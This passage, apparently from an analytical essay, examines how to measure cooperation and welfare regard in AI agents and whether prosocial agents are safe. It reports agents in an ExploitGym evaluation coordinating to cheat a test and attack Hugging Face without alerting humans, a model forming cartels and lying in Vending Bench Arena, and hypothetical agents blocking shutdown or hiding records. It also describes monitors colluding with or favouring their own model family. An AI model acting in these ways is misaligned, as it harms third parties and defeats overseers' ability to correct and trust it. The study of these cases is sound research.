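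### Redesigning the food room

The same kinds of controls would make the food-sharing gridworld much more informative. The predictions below come from analysis, not experiments. They use the earlier estimates that an agent earns 20 points for a meal and 100 for a cooperation event, which occurs whenever its partner eats. A is the agent under test, and B is its partner.

The first change is to remove B. The evaluator counts how often A leaves the food tile, with and without B, at the same levels of hunger:

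$$\Delta = P(\text{A leaves} \mid \text{B is waiting}) - P(\text{A leaves} \mid \text{B is absent})$$

If A leaves the tile on 30% of steps when B is waiting and on 28% when B is absent, only the difference of 2 percentage points could be a response to B.

The second change keeps B in the room but makes it unable to benefit from food. B can still walk to the tile and eat, but it is never hungry and gets no points for eating. A still earns 100 points whenever B eats. An agent that steps aside for the points should still do so, but one that steps aside for B's benefit has no reason to.

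Next, the evaluator varies the cost of yielding. With the cooperation points removed, yielding is no longer profitable, and the evaluator can look for the price at which A stops. Suppose a meal is worth $b$ points to B and $c$ points to A. An agent with weight $w$ on B's points yields if

$$w\,b > (1-w)\,c$$

If B's meal is worth 20 points and A stops yielding once its own meal is worth more than 5, then $w$ is 0.2. The calculation assumes that A isn't hungry and doesn't expect B to return the favor. To prevent that expectation, B could leave the room for good after eating.

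The last change still describes the game as food sharing but reverses the payoffs, so A now loses 100 points whenever B eats. A has to be able to learn this from the listed numbers or a practice episode, because otherwise no agent could respond to the change.

The table shows what four idealized agents would do. The reward maximizer chooses whatever earns it the most points. The imitator is a language model that continues the story the way such stories usually go.

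| Version of the room | Reward maximizer | Incompetent agent | Imitator of cooperative text | Other-regarding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yields when not hungry | Often off the tile by accident | Takes turns | Takes turns |
| No partner | Stays and eats | No change | Probably stays and eats | Stays and eats |
| Partner can't benefit | Still yields | No change | Probably still takes turns | Stays and eats |
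| Meal worth more to A | Yields until a meal pays more than cooperation | No change | Little change | Yields less as the cost rises |
| No cooperation points | Stays and eats | No change | Takes turns | Yields if the cost is low enough |
| Points lost when B eats, same description | Keeps B off the tile | No change | Takes turns | Yields only if B's gain outweighs the loss |

The incompetent agent is the easiest to identify, because it leaves the tile equally often whatever the evaluator changes. The evaluator can identify the reward maximizer by removing the cooperation points. The imitator and the other-regarding agent differ most clearly when B can't benefit, so that version is worth running even if the evaluator can run only a few versions.

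An agent trained to step aside for points may keep doing so after the points are gone, as the rats may have done with the door. The experimenter should therefore train it in every version of the room, with a visible sign of which version it is in. Testing it in a new version without retraining would mainly measure habit.

Even the full set of controls can't separate some explanations. If the designer builds B's welfare into A's reward, a reward maximizer and an other-regarding agent do the same thing in every row. Anyone who reads the code can see the reward, but whether maximizing it counts as caring about B depends on how we define caring.

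A language model that imitates a thoughtful person is just as hard to distinguish from one that has some regard for B. A thoughtful character in a story wouldn't offer food to someone who can't use it, and would hesitate if helping meant giving up a lot. The model might also recognize the experiment and do what the experimenter seems to want, much like a volunteer in one of Levitt and List's laboratories. Hiding the purpose of the test, as the decoy session did in London, would help prevent this, but it wouldn't distinguish regard for B from a very good imitation of it.

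## Do results in toy environments predict behavior in richer systems?

Better controls can show why an agent steps off a food tile, but not whether the same agent would leave computing time for a colleague. Economists who pooled studies of people found a weak link between behavior in games and other behavior, with an average correlation of 0.14. For artificial agents, there is less evidence for a prediction the more the richer system differs from the toy environment.

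Most studies test agents on new layouts or with new partners in the same world. Melting Pot was built to test this kind of generalization, and the trained agents in the food room often failed at it. Some did far better on a fixed map than on changing ones. Fewer studies test whether behavior in one toy world predicts behavior in another, for instance whether an agent that cleans a river will also avoid overharvesting an orchard.

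A company choosing a model would want to predict its behavior in realistic work. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, say that no earlier study had tested whether scores in economic games predict performance in realistic team tasks. Nearly all the evidence on this question comes from their paper.

### New stories and new partners

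In 2024, many of the organizers of the Melting Pot contest ran a second one for language-model agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the results. Concordia is a text simulator in which agents write what they want to do, and a game master, itself run by a language model, decides what happens. The contest had five settings:

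- Friends prefer different pubs but want to spend the evening together.
- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages.
- Two villages need an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and talk between rounds.

All 25 final entries used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, which controls what the model remembers and what it considers before it acts. They had two months to try their agents on public scenarios. The organizers then tested the agents on 14 unseen scenarios, which varied the time, the place, the number of players and the partners. An agent's score was its own return, but the organizers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding arrangements that also benefited others.

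The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score in a scenario) to 1 (the highest). Only five did clearly better than a simple baseline agent. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios, and Smith and colleagues suspect that teams had tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios. Participants complained that the evaluation model changed partway through the contest, which may account for some of the drop.

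In the final, the five leading agents and the baseline played one another. MegaMind, which ranked first in the main evaluation, came last of the six by Elo rating, a system from chess that infers strength from wins and losses. The agent that ranked fourth in the main evaluation won. The correlation between the six agents' Elo rankings in the main evaluation and the final is −0.14. Three rankings based on voting rules put MegaMind fourth in the final instead of last, which raises the correlation to about 0.26.

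The five leaders had started only 26 Elo points apart, a gap at which the first should beat the fifth just 54% of the time, so some reshuffling was likely. But MegaMind finished behind the baseline after starting 111 points ahead of it. MegaMind chooses among several built-in personalities to counter its opponents, which may work better against the organizers' characters than against other teams' agents.

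The contest gave more support to the organizers' ideas about what makes a scenario difficult. Before the contest, they labeled each setting with the skills it required. Having to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behavior lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points for each skill. Statistical models that used these labels, the setting and the agent's role predicted unseen scores better than the agent's own average did for most agents, but worse for some.

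### Rules that change

The contest changed the story but kept the basic dilemmas. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues also change the rules and hide them from the players. In OpenCleanup, their version of Clean Up, waste comes in five colors and three shades, and an agent must pick up two tools in the right order to treat each kind. The game has 57,657,600 possible sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, an apple's color and ripeness determine how many points it gives and how quickly another grows in its place.

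Guo and colleagues tested eight recent models in teams of five copies, with three sets of rules per world. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules. The agents couldn't talk to one another, but each could keep notes from one trial to the next.

What the models learned about the rules generally stayed useful. In OpenCleanup, almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first. Cooperation was less durable. Guo and colleagues measured how widely a team shared the cleaning with an effective number of cleaners:

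$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the waste cleared. The result is 5 if all five agents clear the same amount, and about 1.7 if one clears 70% and another 30%. This number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that was still learning to use the tools.

A team with fewer cleaners may have divided the work sensibly, so Guo and colleagues also counted the total waste cleared. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept their cleaning and returns high. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and two other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less, as we would expect if more of their members were free riding. One GPT-6-Luna agent wrote in its notes that it could rely on the others' cleaning while it harvested.

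In OpenHarvest, every team ate its orchard bare before the end of the trial. Claude Opus 5.5 made its orchard last longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, while the other models earned between 8.3 and 10.2. Claude ate 72% of its apples at their most valuable stage and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash only 37%, though both had discovered 76% of the payoffs, so Claude's higher score wasn't due to knowing more about the rules. Even Claude's agents became less restrained, and from the third trial almost all of them concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile.

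Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river and did a growing share of the work. In OpenHarvest, with the same partners, it stopped leaving apples to regrow. An evaluator who tested it only in OpenCleanup would have wrongly expected it to cooperate in OpenHarvest.

According to Guo and colleagues, Claude gave up reward by cleaning, because it earned far less than in a team of its own copies. But it may have earned less mostly because its partners were worse. In a separate test, the researchers told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in a group of only defectors, because no apples grow unless someone cleans. In OpenHarvest, an agent always earned more by defecting. A purely self-interested agent might therefore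 clean the river in OpenCleanup when its partners do little cleaning, and strip the orchard in OpenHarvest, just as Claude did.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models from different providers now play competitive games similarly but still differ in how much they cooperate. If so, a buyer could learn something from a cooperation score that they couldn't learn from a test of competitive skill. The paper leaves open whether the pattern persists when researchers reword the games, add new ones or let the models negotiate in ordinary language.

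### Six games

Kumar and colleagues gave 41 open-weight models six economic games, then ran more than 15,000 simulations in which teams of these models wrote scientific reports. The games are attractive in practice because they take much less computation. The researchers estimate that about 20 plays of a game give a reliable score using under 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while a typical run of the reporting task uses about 164,000.

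In the standard version of each game, ten copies of a model play in two groups of five. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 10, and the average choice is the model's score.

| Game | The number chosen | Payoff | Best choice for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | Effort | Twice the lowest effort of all ten players, minus one's own effort | 10 |
| Commons | Tokens taken from a pool of 100 | Tokens taken, plus an equal share of the remainder, which triples | 0 |
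| Commons with sanctions | As above | As above, but players can then pay 1 token to take 2 from a member of their own group | 0 |
| Collective Risk | Tokens given per round | Tokens kept, with a 50% chance that everyone loses them if total gifts over ten rounds are below 100 | About 1 |
| O-Ring | Units withdrawn to do one's part of a job | 20 if both groups produce enough, minus the units withdrawn | 6 |
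| Public goods | Tokens given to one's own group | Tokens kept, plus an equal share of the group's tokens, which double | 10 |

The public-goods game also has a pool for all ten players, but the score counts only gifts to a player's own group.

Choosing a high number is cooperative in some of these games and selfish or wasteful in others. Some small models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B, chose high numbers in several of them. They put nearly maximum effort into Weakest-Link and took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the commons. In Collective Risk they gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round, many times what the group needed. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish between the games. An evaluator who saw only the Weakest-Link scores would have expected these models to be among the most cooperative in the commons.

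The O-Ring score is the hardest to interpret. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because one careless worker can ruin the whole job. If $w_j$ is what player $j$ withdraws and $W$ is the total withdrawn by all ten players, a group of five produces

$$P = 1000 \times \frac{200 - W}{200} \times \frac{w_1}{10} \times \frac{w_2}{10} \times \cdots \times \frac{w_5}{10}$$

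Both groups need to produce at least 50 for the project to succeed. If everyone withdraws 5 units, each group produces about 23 and the project fails. If everyone withdraws 6, each group produces about 54, and every player earns 20 − 6 = 14 points. If everyone withdraws 10, the project also succeeds, but each player earns only 10. Players give up one point for each unit they withdraw and use the unit to do their share of the work, so withdrawing does not enrich them at others' expense.

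### Writing a report on a shared budget

In the reporting task, four teams work one after another. One prepares the data, the next builds a predictive model, a third evaluates it, and the last writes the report. Each team has two or three agents, and all of them are copies of the same language model. The topics are animal populations, faulty industrial sensors, medical biomarkers and the mapping of natural resources. Because Kumar and colleagues generated the data themselves, they know which findings are correct.

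The four teams pay for every token from a shared budget of between $0.50 and $10. Agents can send messages to other teams or ask them to redo their work. If the money runs out, the report stays unfinished.

GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, graded each report on accuracy, quality and completeness. Accuracy is agreement with the known facts about the data, quality covers things like sound methods and concrete numbers, and completeness depends on how many of seven standard sections the report contains. Its grades correlated strongly with a second AI judge's on quality (0.88) and completeness (0.83), but less on accuracy (0.59). On 50 reports that human experts also graded, its grades differed from theirs by about 0.7 to 0.8 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

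### What the coefficients say

A model's average choice in a game varies from one play to the next. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat it as a noisy estimate of an underlying disposition, $\theta$, and rely less on averages that are noisier. They then predict each outcome $y$, on a scale from 0 to 1, from all six dispositions together:

$$y = \alpha + \beta_1\theta_1 + \beta_2\theta_2 + \cdots + \beta_6\theta_6 + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

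The controls include three benchmarks of general ability, model size, whether the model is a reasoning model, and the conditions of the run, such as its subject and budget. Each $\theta$ is in standard deviations. Each coefficient $\beta$ is the predicted difference in the outcome between two models that are one standard deviation apart in that game and otherwise the same.

| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
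|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link effort | 0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Commons extraction | −0.065 | 0.651 | 0.043 |
| Extraction with sanctions | 0.020 | −0.520 | 0.311 |
| Collective Risk giving | 0.002 | 0.013 | −0.023 |
| Public-goods giving | −0.052 | 0.151 | −0.268 |

Every 95% interval excludes zero except the one for commons extraction and completeness.

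More cooperative play went with better reports on some measures and worse reports on others. Models that put more effort into Weakest-Link wrote reports that were slightly more accurate but lower in quality and less complete. Models that gave more to their group in the public-goods game wrote reports that were higher in quality but less accurate and less complete. Models that took more from the commons, the selfish choice, wrote reports of much higher quality. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models that use more resources also produce more at each stage.

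Only O-Ring withdrawal is related to all three outcomes in the same direction. Kumar and colleagues treat low withdrawal as conserving resources and conclude that models that invest in team production write better reports. But in this game, a player invests in team production by withdrawing. The conclusion makes some sense if the models with high withdrawal took more than 6 units, because they were wasting points. But if the models with low withdrawal took less than 6, they let the project fail and still went on to write the better reports.

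### Is the prediction robust?

According to the abstract, the game profiles "robustly predict" performance, but several coefficients changed sign between two versions of the analysis. The earlier version covered 34 models and 1,462 combinations of model and test conditions. The later one covers 41 models and 3,473 combinations and adds a mathematics benchmark to the controls.

Kumar and colleagues also ran a two-stage check on the later data, which estimates each model's disposition in the games from the games alone. The main analysis also uses the reports to estimate it, so if a model writes unusually good reports, the fit can adjust its estimated disposition to match. This makes the games look more predictive than they are.

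| Game score and outcome | 34 models | 41 models | 41 models, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-Ring withdrawal, completeness | −0.216 | −0.232 | −0.214 |
| Weakest-Link effort, quality | 0.091 | −0.039 | −0.051 |
| Weakest-Link effort, completeness | 0.150 | −0.096 | −0.022 |
| Commons extraction, quality | 0.827 | 0.651 | 0.418 |
| Extraction with sanctions, quality | −0.632 | −0.520 | −0.261 |
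| Extraction with sanctions, completeness | −0.578 | 0.311 | 0.119 |

The O-Ring result held when the data grew, but the Weakest-Link results for quality and completeness reversed. The relationship between extraction with sanctions and completeness also reversed. In the earlier data, models that kept taking tokens despite possible punishment wrote worse and less complete reports, and Kumar and colleagues inferred that sensitivity to punishment helps a team. In the later data, such models wrote more complete reports, which undermines that inference.

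In the two-stage check, most coefficients keep their signs, but the two largest shrink from 0.651 to 0.418 and from −0.520 to −0.261. Kumar and colleagues nonetheless take the check as evidence that the leakage is minimal.

Those two coefficients are hard to interpret separately. The coefficient of 0.651 means that predicted quality rises by nearly two thirds of the whole scale when a model takes one standard deviation more in the ordinary commons game but no more in the version with sanctions. The two games are almost the same, so a model that takes more in one probably takes more in the other. If it takes one standard deviation more in both, its predicted quality rises by 0.651 − 0.520 = 0.131.

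The same sum is 0.195 in the earlier analysis and 0.157 in the two-stage check. The sum changes much less than the separate coefficients, which is typical when two predictors are so closely related that their effects can't be separated in the data. Kumar and colleagues don't report the correlations among the six games, which would show whether that happened here.

The intervals are probably too narrow as well. A model's game scores are the same in every run, so they vary only between the 41 models, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Their equation nevertheless treats all 3,473 combinations as independent. Each model supplies about 85 of them, and some models will do well or badly throughout for reasons that neither the games nor the benchmarks capture. If such reasons account for a tenth of the unexplained variation, the correct intervals are about three times as wide:

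$$\sqrt{1 + (85 - 1) \times 0.1} \approx 3.1$$

The O-Ring coefficients would then still differ from zero, but none of the Weakest-Link coefficients would. The number of independent models is even smaller than 41, because ten of the 41 are versions of Qwen3.

Kumar and colleagues also don't test their predictions on models left out of the fit. They could fit the equation to eleven of the twelve model families, predict the results of the twelfth, and repeat this for each family. Comparing the predictions made with and without the game scores would show how much the games improve on ordinary benchmarks alone.

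Capability is the obvious rival explanation, since a more capable model might both play and write better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) offers some evidence that capability and cooperation are separate. It tested eight models in a collaborative task where an agent loses nothing by helping, and found a correlation of only 0.16 between general capability and cooperation. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 achieved 17%. But with only eight models, the data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.6 to 0.8.

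### Was there anything to share?

A reliable link between behavior in the games and the quality of the reports would show only that the games predict task performance, and agents can write a good report without being generous. All the agents in a simulation work on the same report, and none gains by using more of the budget than the others. An agent that hoards credits to do its own part well might even improve the report.

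The shared budget was supposed to create some tension, but it seems to have been too large, since most teams could spend what they liked without leaving the next team short. At the paper's prices, a run with the median number of tokens costs about 15 cents. For 39 of the 41 models, the average run cost less than 50 cents, the smallest budget. Accordingly, neither the size of the budget nor hiding it from the agents had a detectable effect on any outcome.

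Kumar and colleagues also looked for cooperation inside the teams by counting words and phrases about cooperation and self-interest in the agents' discussions. They found no significant relationship between these counts and behavior in the games. The word lists may have missed subtler differences.

They also ran some simulations with an instruction to reason about what other agents think and want. The instruction moved choices in the games toward the best outcome for the group by about 3.5% of the distance between the selfish choice and the best one. In the reporting task, it changed accuracy and quality by 0.002 or less and raised completeness by 0.023. This comparison uses the same models with and without the instruction, which is an advantage, but the change in the games was so small that a matching change in the reports would have been hard to detect.

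### The missing experiment

To find out whether games predict sharing in a realistic task, researchers would have to measure sharing in that task too. Suppose two groups of agents are writing separate reports for different clients and share computing time, but there isn't enough for both to do everything they want. The evaluator records how much time each group leaves for the other, how much its own report suffers, and how much the other group gains. Kumar and colleagues' software already has a shared budget, so they could adapt it by giving the groups separate reports and cutting the budget to, say, two thirds of what the two groups would normally use together.

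The researchers would first collect the game scores, varying the order and names of the options, and publish their predictions before the agents start work. They should include at least one game in which high numbers are generous and one in which they are selfish, so that a habit of answering "10" isn't mistaken for generosity or selfishness.

The number of models seriously limits which correlations researchers can detect. With 41 models, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant. Researchers would need about 85 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 400 for a correlation of 0.14, the average among people. There may not be 400 language models that differ enough to count as separate data points.

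Researchers could avoid this problem by training several copies of one model to be more or less cooperative in the games, then testing whether the more cooperative copies leave more computing time for the other group. The copies would have the same size and initial training, which would remove many of the differences that Kumar and colleagues had to control for statistically. The researchers would still need to check that the extra training hadn't made some copies less competent, because an agent that stops before finishing its task also leaves more computing time for others.

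## Is a prosocial agent a safe agent?

An agent that leaves computing time for others might still refuse to stop when its operator tells it to. Research on cooperation and research on this kind of safety began separately, even at DeepMind. In 2017, some of its researchers published Gathering and Commons Harvest, while others released *AI safety gridworlds*, a set of nine test environments for eight safety problems. Pihlakas later extended this set.

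| Environment | What a safe agent does | Anyone else involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Leaves alone a button that would prevent its interruption | Warehouse workers, but only in the story |
| Side effects | Pushes a box only to where it can be pushed back | No |
| Absent supervisor | Keeps off a forbidden tile even when unwatched | A supervisor, who is only a signal |
| Boat race | Sails around the track instead of back and forth over one tile | No |
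| Tomato watering | Waters tomatoes instead of wearing a bucket that makes them all look watered | No |
| Whisky and gold | Avoids whisky that would make its moves mostly random | No |
| Lava world | Stays out of the lava after a bridge has moved | No |
| Friend or foe | Adapts to whoever hid the reward | A friend and a foe |
| Island navigation | Stays out of the water, even while learning | No |

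None of these gridworlds requires the agent to care about another's welfare. Friend or foe comes closest, because the agent does best with the friend by always choosing the same box, so the friend can easily predict where to put the reward. But only the agent gets points, so it has no way to benefit the friend. The designers said they left out multi-agent problems because these were harder to turn into gridworlds, not because they considered them unimportant.

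Each environment has a reward that the agent sees and a performance function, or safety score, that it doesn't. In the first five environments, the two differ. For example, an agent that steps on the forbidden tile loses 30 points of reward only if the supervisor is present, but its safety score falls by 30 either way. In the other four, the reward and the safety score are the same, and the agent has to earn the reward despite some complication.

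The hidden score also includes success at the task. An agent that does nothing is safe in all these environments, but it can score lower than one that reaches its goal unsafely.

### Four combinations

An agent can be prosocial without being safe, and vice versa, if prosocial means benefiting others and safe means causing no serious harm and remaining open to correction.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
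| Prosocial | A delivery robot holds doors for people and stops when its operator tells it to | A hospital scheduling agent blocks its own shutdown so that it can find beds for more patients |
| Not prosocial | A chess program beats every beginner and closes when told to | A sales agent lies to customers and deletes the records its manager would check |

The scheduling agent's concern for patients gives it a reason to resist correction. The off-switch environment can illustrate this. In it, an agent has to cross a tile that stops it half the time, and a stopped agent stays there until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can first take a detour to a button that disables the interruption. It loses 1 point per step.

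Suppose the goal is worth $V$ points, the direct route takes $T$ steps, the detour adds $d$ steps, and the designer adds a penalty of $c$ points for pressing the button. An agent that maximizes its expected reward will press it if

$$d + c < \tfrac{1}{2}\,(V + 100 - T)$$

In the original environment, the goal is worth 50 points and there is no penalty for pressing the button. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour to the button adds 5, a penalty above 65 is enough to stop the agent from pressing it. If reaching the goal also delivers a meal worth 40 points to someone else, and the agent values those points as much as its own, the goal is worth 90 to it and the penalty has to be above 85. A penalty of 75 would stop the selfish agent but not the altruistic one.

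This doesn't mean altruistic agents are generally less safe. An agent that also gave enough weight to the workers it might run into would leave the button alone. So whether altruism makes an agent safer depends on whose welfare it considers and whether it gives any weight to being correctable.

### Who is outside the group?

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects cooperate by refusing to testify against each other. If they are guilty, their cooperation is bad for everyone who wants the crime solved. The payoff table lists only the two suspects' outcomes, so it doesn't show the effect on anyone else.

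Sellers who fix prices are in the same position. Suppose two sellers offer an item that costs them 4 to make. Eight buyers would pay up to 10 for it and two would pay up to 8. Each seller can charge 9 or 7. Buyers choose the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the sales if their prices are equal.

| | Each seller's profit | Both sellers | Buyers' gain | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 9 | 20 | 40 | 8 | 48 |
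| Both charge 7 | 15 | 30 | 26 | 56 |

If only one seller charges 7, that seller earns 30 and the other earns nothing. For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means keeping the price high. When they cooperate, they gain 10 in total and the buyers lose 18. The price-fixing sellers would score 1 on Tewolde and colleagues' 0-to-1 scale for joint gains.

Agents collude when they cooperate in ways that harm others or defeat the purpose of the people they work for. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude colluded by forming illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending businesses. Claude also lied and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behavior to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. The behavior disappeared in a later model,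 Opus 4.8, when Anthropic left that training out.

Collusion is a particular problem when developers use one model to check another's work. The check depends on the monitor reporting what it finds, so a monitor that hides problems in the other model's work has cooperated with it but failed at its job. Adding more agents to a safety test doesn't help if the evaluator rewards all cooperation among them.

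### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organization METR went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' motives. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents as remarkably cooperative with one another.

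Most agents freely shared what they discovered, even when sharing didn't help with their own tasks. Some passed on their notes as their time ran out. METR found few explicit trades and no sign of agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but might help the group learn how the test was scored. In several cases, the volunteer crashed or ended its own run.

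This group was working together to cheat on the test, and the attack grew out of that project. The group would still get an excellent cooperation score if we counted only benefits to the other agents. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but these thoughts rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. METR found only three to six cases of agents considering whether to alert a human, and none of them tried to do so.

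METR also had AI systems label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
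| Resetting the software they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group, or reciprocity | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined the attack to get a passing score, and a minority also mentioned helping others. The desire to help is clearer in the risky experiments. One agent, for example, decided to send the group information after its own run ended, when it could no longer use the information itself, and called this altruistic.

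### How much did the agents give up?

Many of the volunteers believed their own scores were already lost. One reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". An agent in this position needs to care very little about its peers in order to volunteer.

Suppose an agent has a probability $q$ of passing its task and would give that up to help $n$ peers, each of whom would become more likely to pass by $\Delta$. If it puts weight $w$ on its peers' success and $1-w$ on its own, it volunteers when

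$$w\,n\,\Delta > (1-w)\,q$$

If 300 peers each gain one percentage point, the group can expect three more passes. An agent with a 5% chance of passing should then volunteer if $w$ is above about 0.016, while an agent with a 50% chance should volunteer only if $w$ is above about 0.14. These numbers are invented, but one agent that pressured a volunteer did argue that the experiment would save hundreds of others. An extreme sacrifice can therefore be weak evidence of altruism if the agent thinks it has little to lose.

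A better test is what agents did when they still had a good chance of passing their own tasks. Redwood Research, which published the same report and whose chief scientist worked on the investigation, describes the agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment. The agent believed it could pass its own task, compared that chance with the likely benefit to the group, and canceled its experiment minutes before submitting its answer. Although this is only one agent, its behavior is consistent with giving its peers some weight, but less than its own task.

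### Why did they help?

Regard for peers is only one explanation. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. In its report on the incident, the company says agents occasionally found unofficial channels during training, even when the tool was switched off, and that training then reinforced this behavior. Serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident.

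A model trained to work under another agent may also treat a stranger's request as an instruction. Coordinators on the message board assigned hundreds of tasks, and some recruited agents for the risky experiments. One agent that hesitated over one of these experiments reasoned that it should obey the collective. Redwood Research suggests that agents may have treated requests as instructions, but the investigation didn't cover how their behavior arose in training.

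Another hypothesis is that OpenAI rewarded agents for the success of a group. Suppose five agents each receive the sum of the group's scores. If one gives up a 10% chance of passing to raise each partner's chance by 5 percentage points, the group loses 0.1 expected passes and gains 0.2. Training would reinforce the sacrifice, and the agent might continue to make it in a test where nobody shares its score.

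The agents may also have seen the group as a single self. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of how models treat one another, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) point out that if an agent identifies with the swarm, its sacrifice benefits a larger self rather than someone else. They also mention an explanation from decision theory. Nearly identical agents can expect one another to reason alike, so each may do better on average if all of them are disposed to volunteer when their own tasks look hopeless.

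OpenAI emphasizes the situation more. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that work for a long time on an impossible task have a reason to look for another way to pass and the time to find one.

These explanations make different predictions. An agent that follows instructions should make sacrifices when another agent asks, even if the sacrifices do little good. An agent that weighs benefits should respond more to how many peers it can help and what it stands to lose. An agent that identifies with the group should help copies of itself more than other models. METR's evidence includes agents that deferred to orders and agents that weighed the benefits, so more than one explanation may be right. Researchers could test these explanations by replaying the same moment many times, without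 access to real systems, and changing only the request, the benefit or the peer's identity.

### How do models treat one another?

Cassel and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 in more ordinary situations. They define an agent as having welfare regard if it tends to consider whether its actions will help or hurt others that may have a welfare of their own, and does so for those others' sake, whether or not they are useful to anyone else. The definition doesn't assume that language models have welfare, which remains disputed.

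There were seven settings. In four of them, the model under test had these roles:

- As a manager, it gives a coding task to another agent, which then receives hostile comments on its work. The model can comfort the agent or file a complaint about the reviewer.
- As a coworker, it has filled a shared computing queue with its own jobs when a second agent arrives. It can give up some of its places.
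- As a peer, it sees messages from an agent that is struggling with a difficult proof. It can offer encouragement or practical help.
- As a researcher, it has to design an experiment that might be bad for another model, such as giving it an impossible task. It can raise concerns, refuse, or add protections such as a way for the model to leave.

Two other settings also involve sharing resources with a coworker. In the last setting, the model monitors and can intervene in a conversation where one agent treats another harshly.

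Averaged over all seven settings, Claude showed apparent welfare regard 38% of the time and the other models 27% to 32%, with Grok second to last and GPT last. All three authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or belong to its fellowship program. Despite its low average, Grok was the most willing to give up its places in the computing queue and, as a monitor, the most likely to intervene for a distressed agent. It almost never comforted the agent it managed and never comforted a struggling peer.

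How the models rank depends on which acts the average includes and how much weight each gets. Suppose model A comforts others in 60% of cases and shares resources in 10%, while model B comforts others in 5% and shares resources in 50%. With equal weights, A scores 35% and B scores 27.5%. If comforting gets less than about 42% of the weight, B ranks first. A company whose agents compete for computing time would care much more about sharing, so the overall ranking could lead it to choose the wrong model.

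When a model shares by giving up its place in the queue, it also delays the work its user asked for. Cassel and colleagues recognize that such an agent departs from its assignment to serve an interest its operator didn't mention. The act is prosocial toward the other agent, but whether it is acceptable depends on how urgent the user's work is and whether the user would agree.

### Regard for whom?

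In one variant of the monitor setting, Cassel and colleagues told Claude how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened. Claude always intervened when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose. This result covers only the three of six conversations in which the number made a difference. Claude was also much more likely to abandon its own work for a peer that expressed strong distress. An agent with real concern for others should respond both to how much help is needed and to what would go undone if it helped, though an agent that imitates a considerate person would too.

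Other influences are harder to justify. In one resource-sharing setting, when the experimenters labeled GPT-5.5 as Claude Opus 4.8, Claude gave it resources 51% of the time, but when they labeled Claude Opus 4.8 as GPT-5.5, Claude gave it resources only 15% of the time. The label had a clear effect, and the experiment detected no effect of the actual model. When Claude shared with a peer labeled as Claude, its stated reason was usually that it was maximizing efficiency. With other peers, its stated reason was usually that it had to focus on its own task.

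Favoring one's own model family is also a safety problem. If a Claude monitor is more lenient toward agents it identifies as Claude, it may overlook their misconduct. Gemini also favored its own family on average, while Grok treated other Grok models worse than models from other families.

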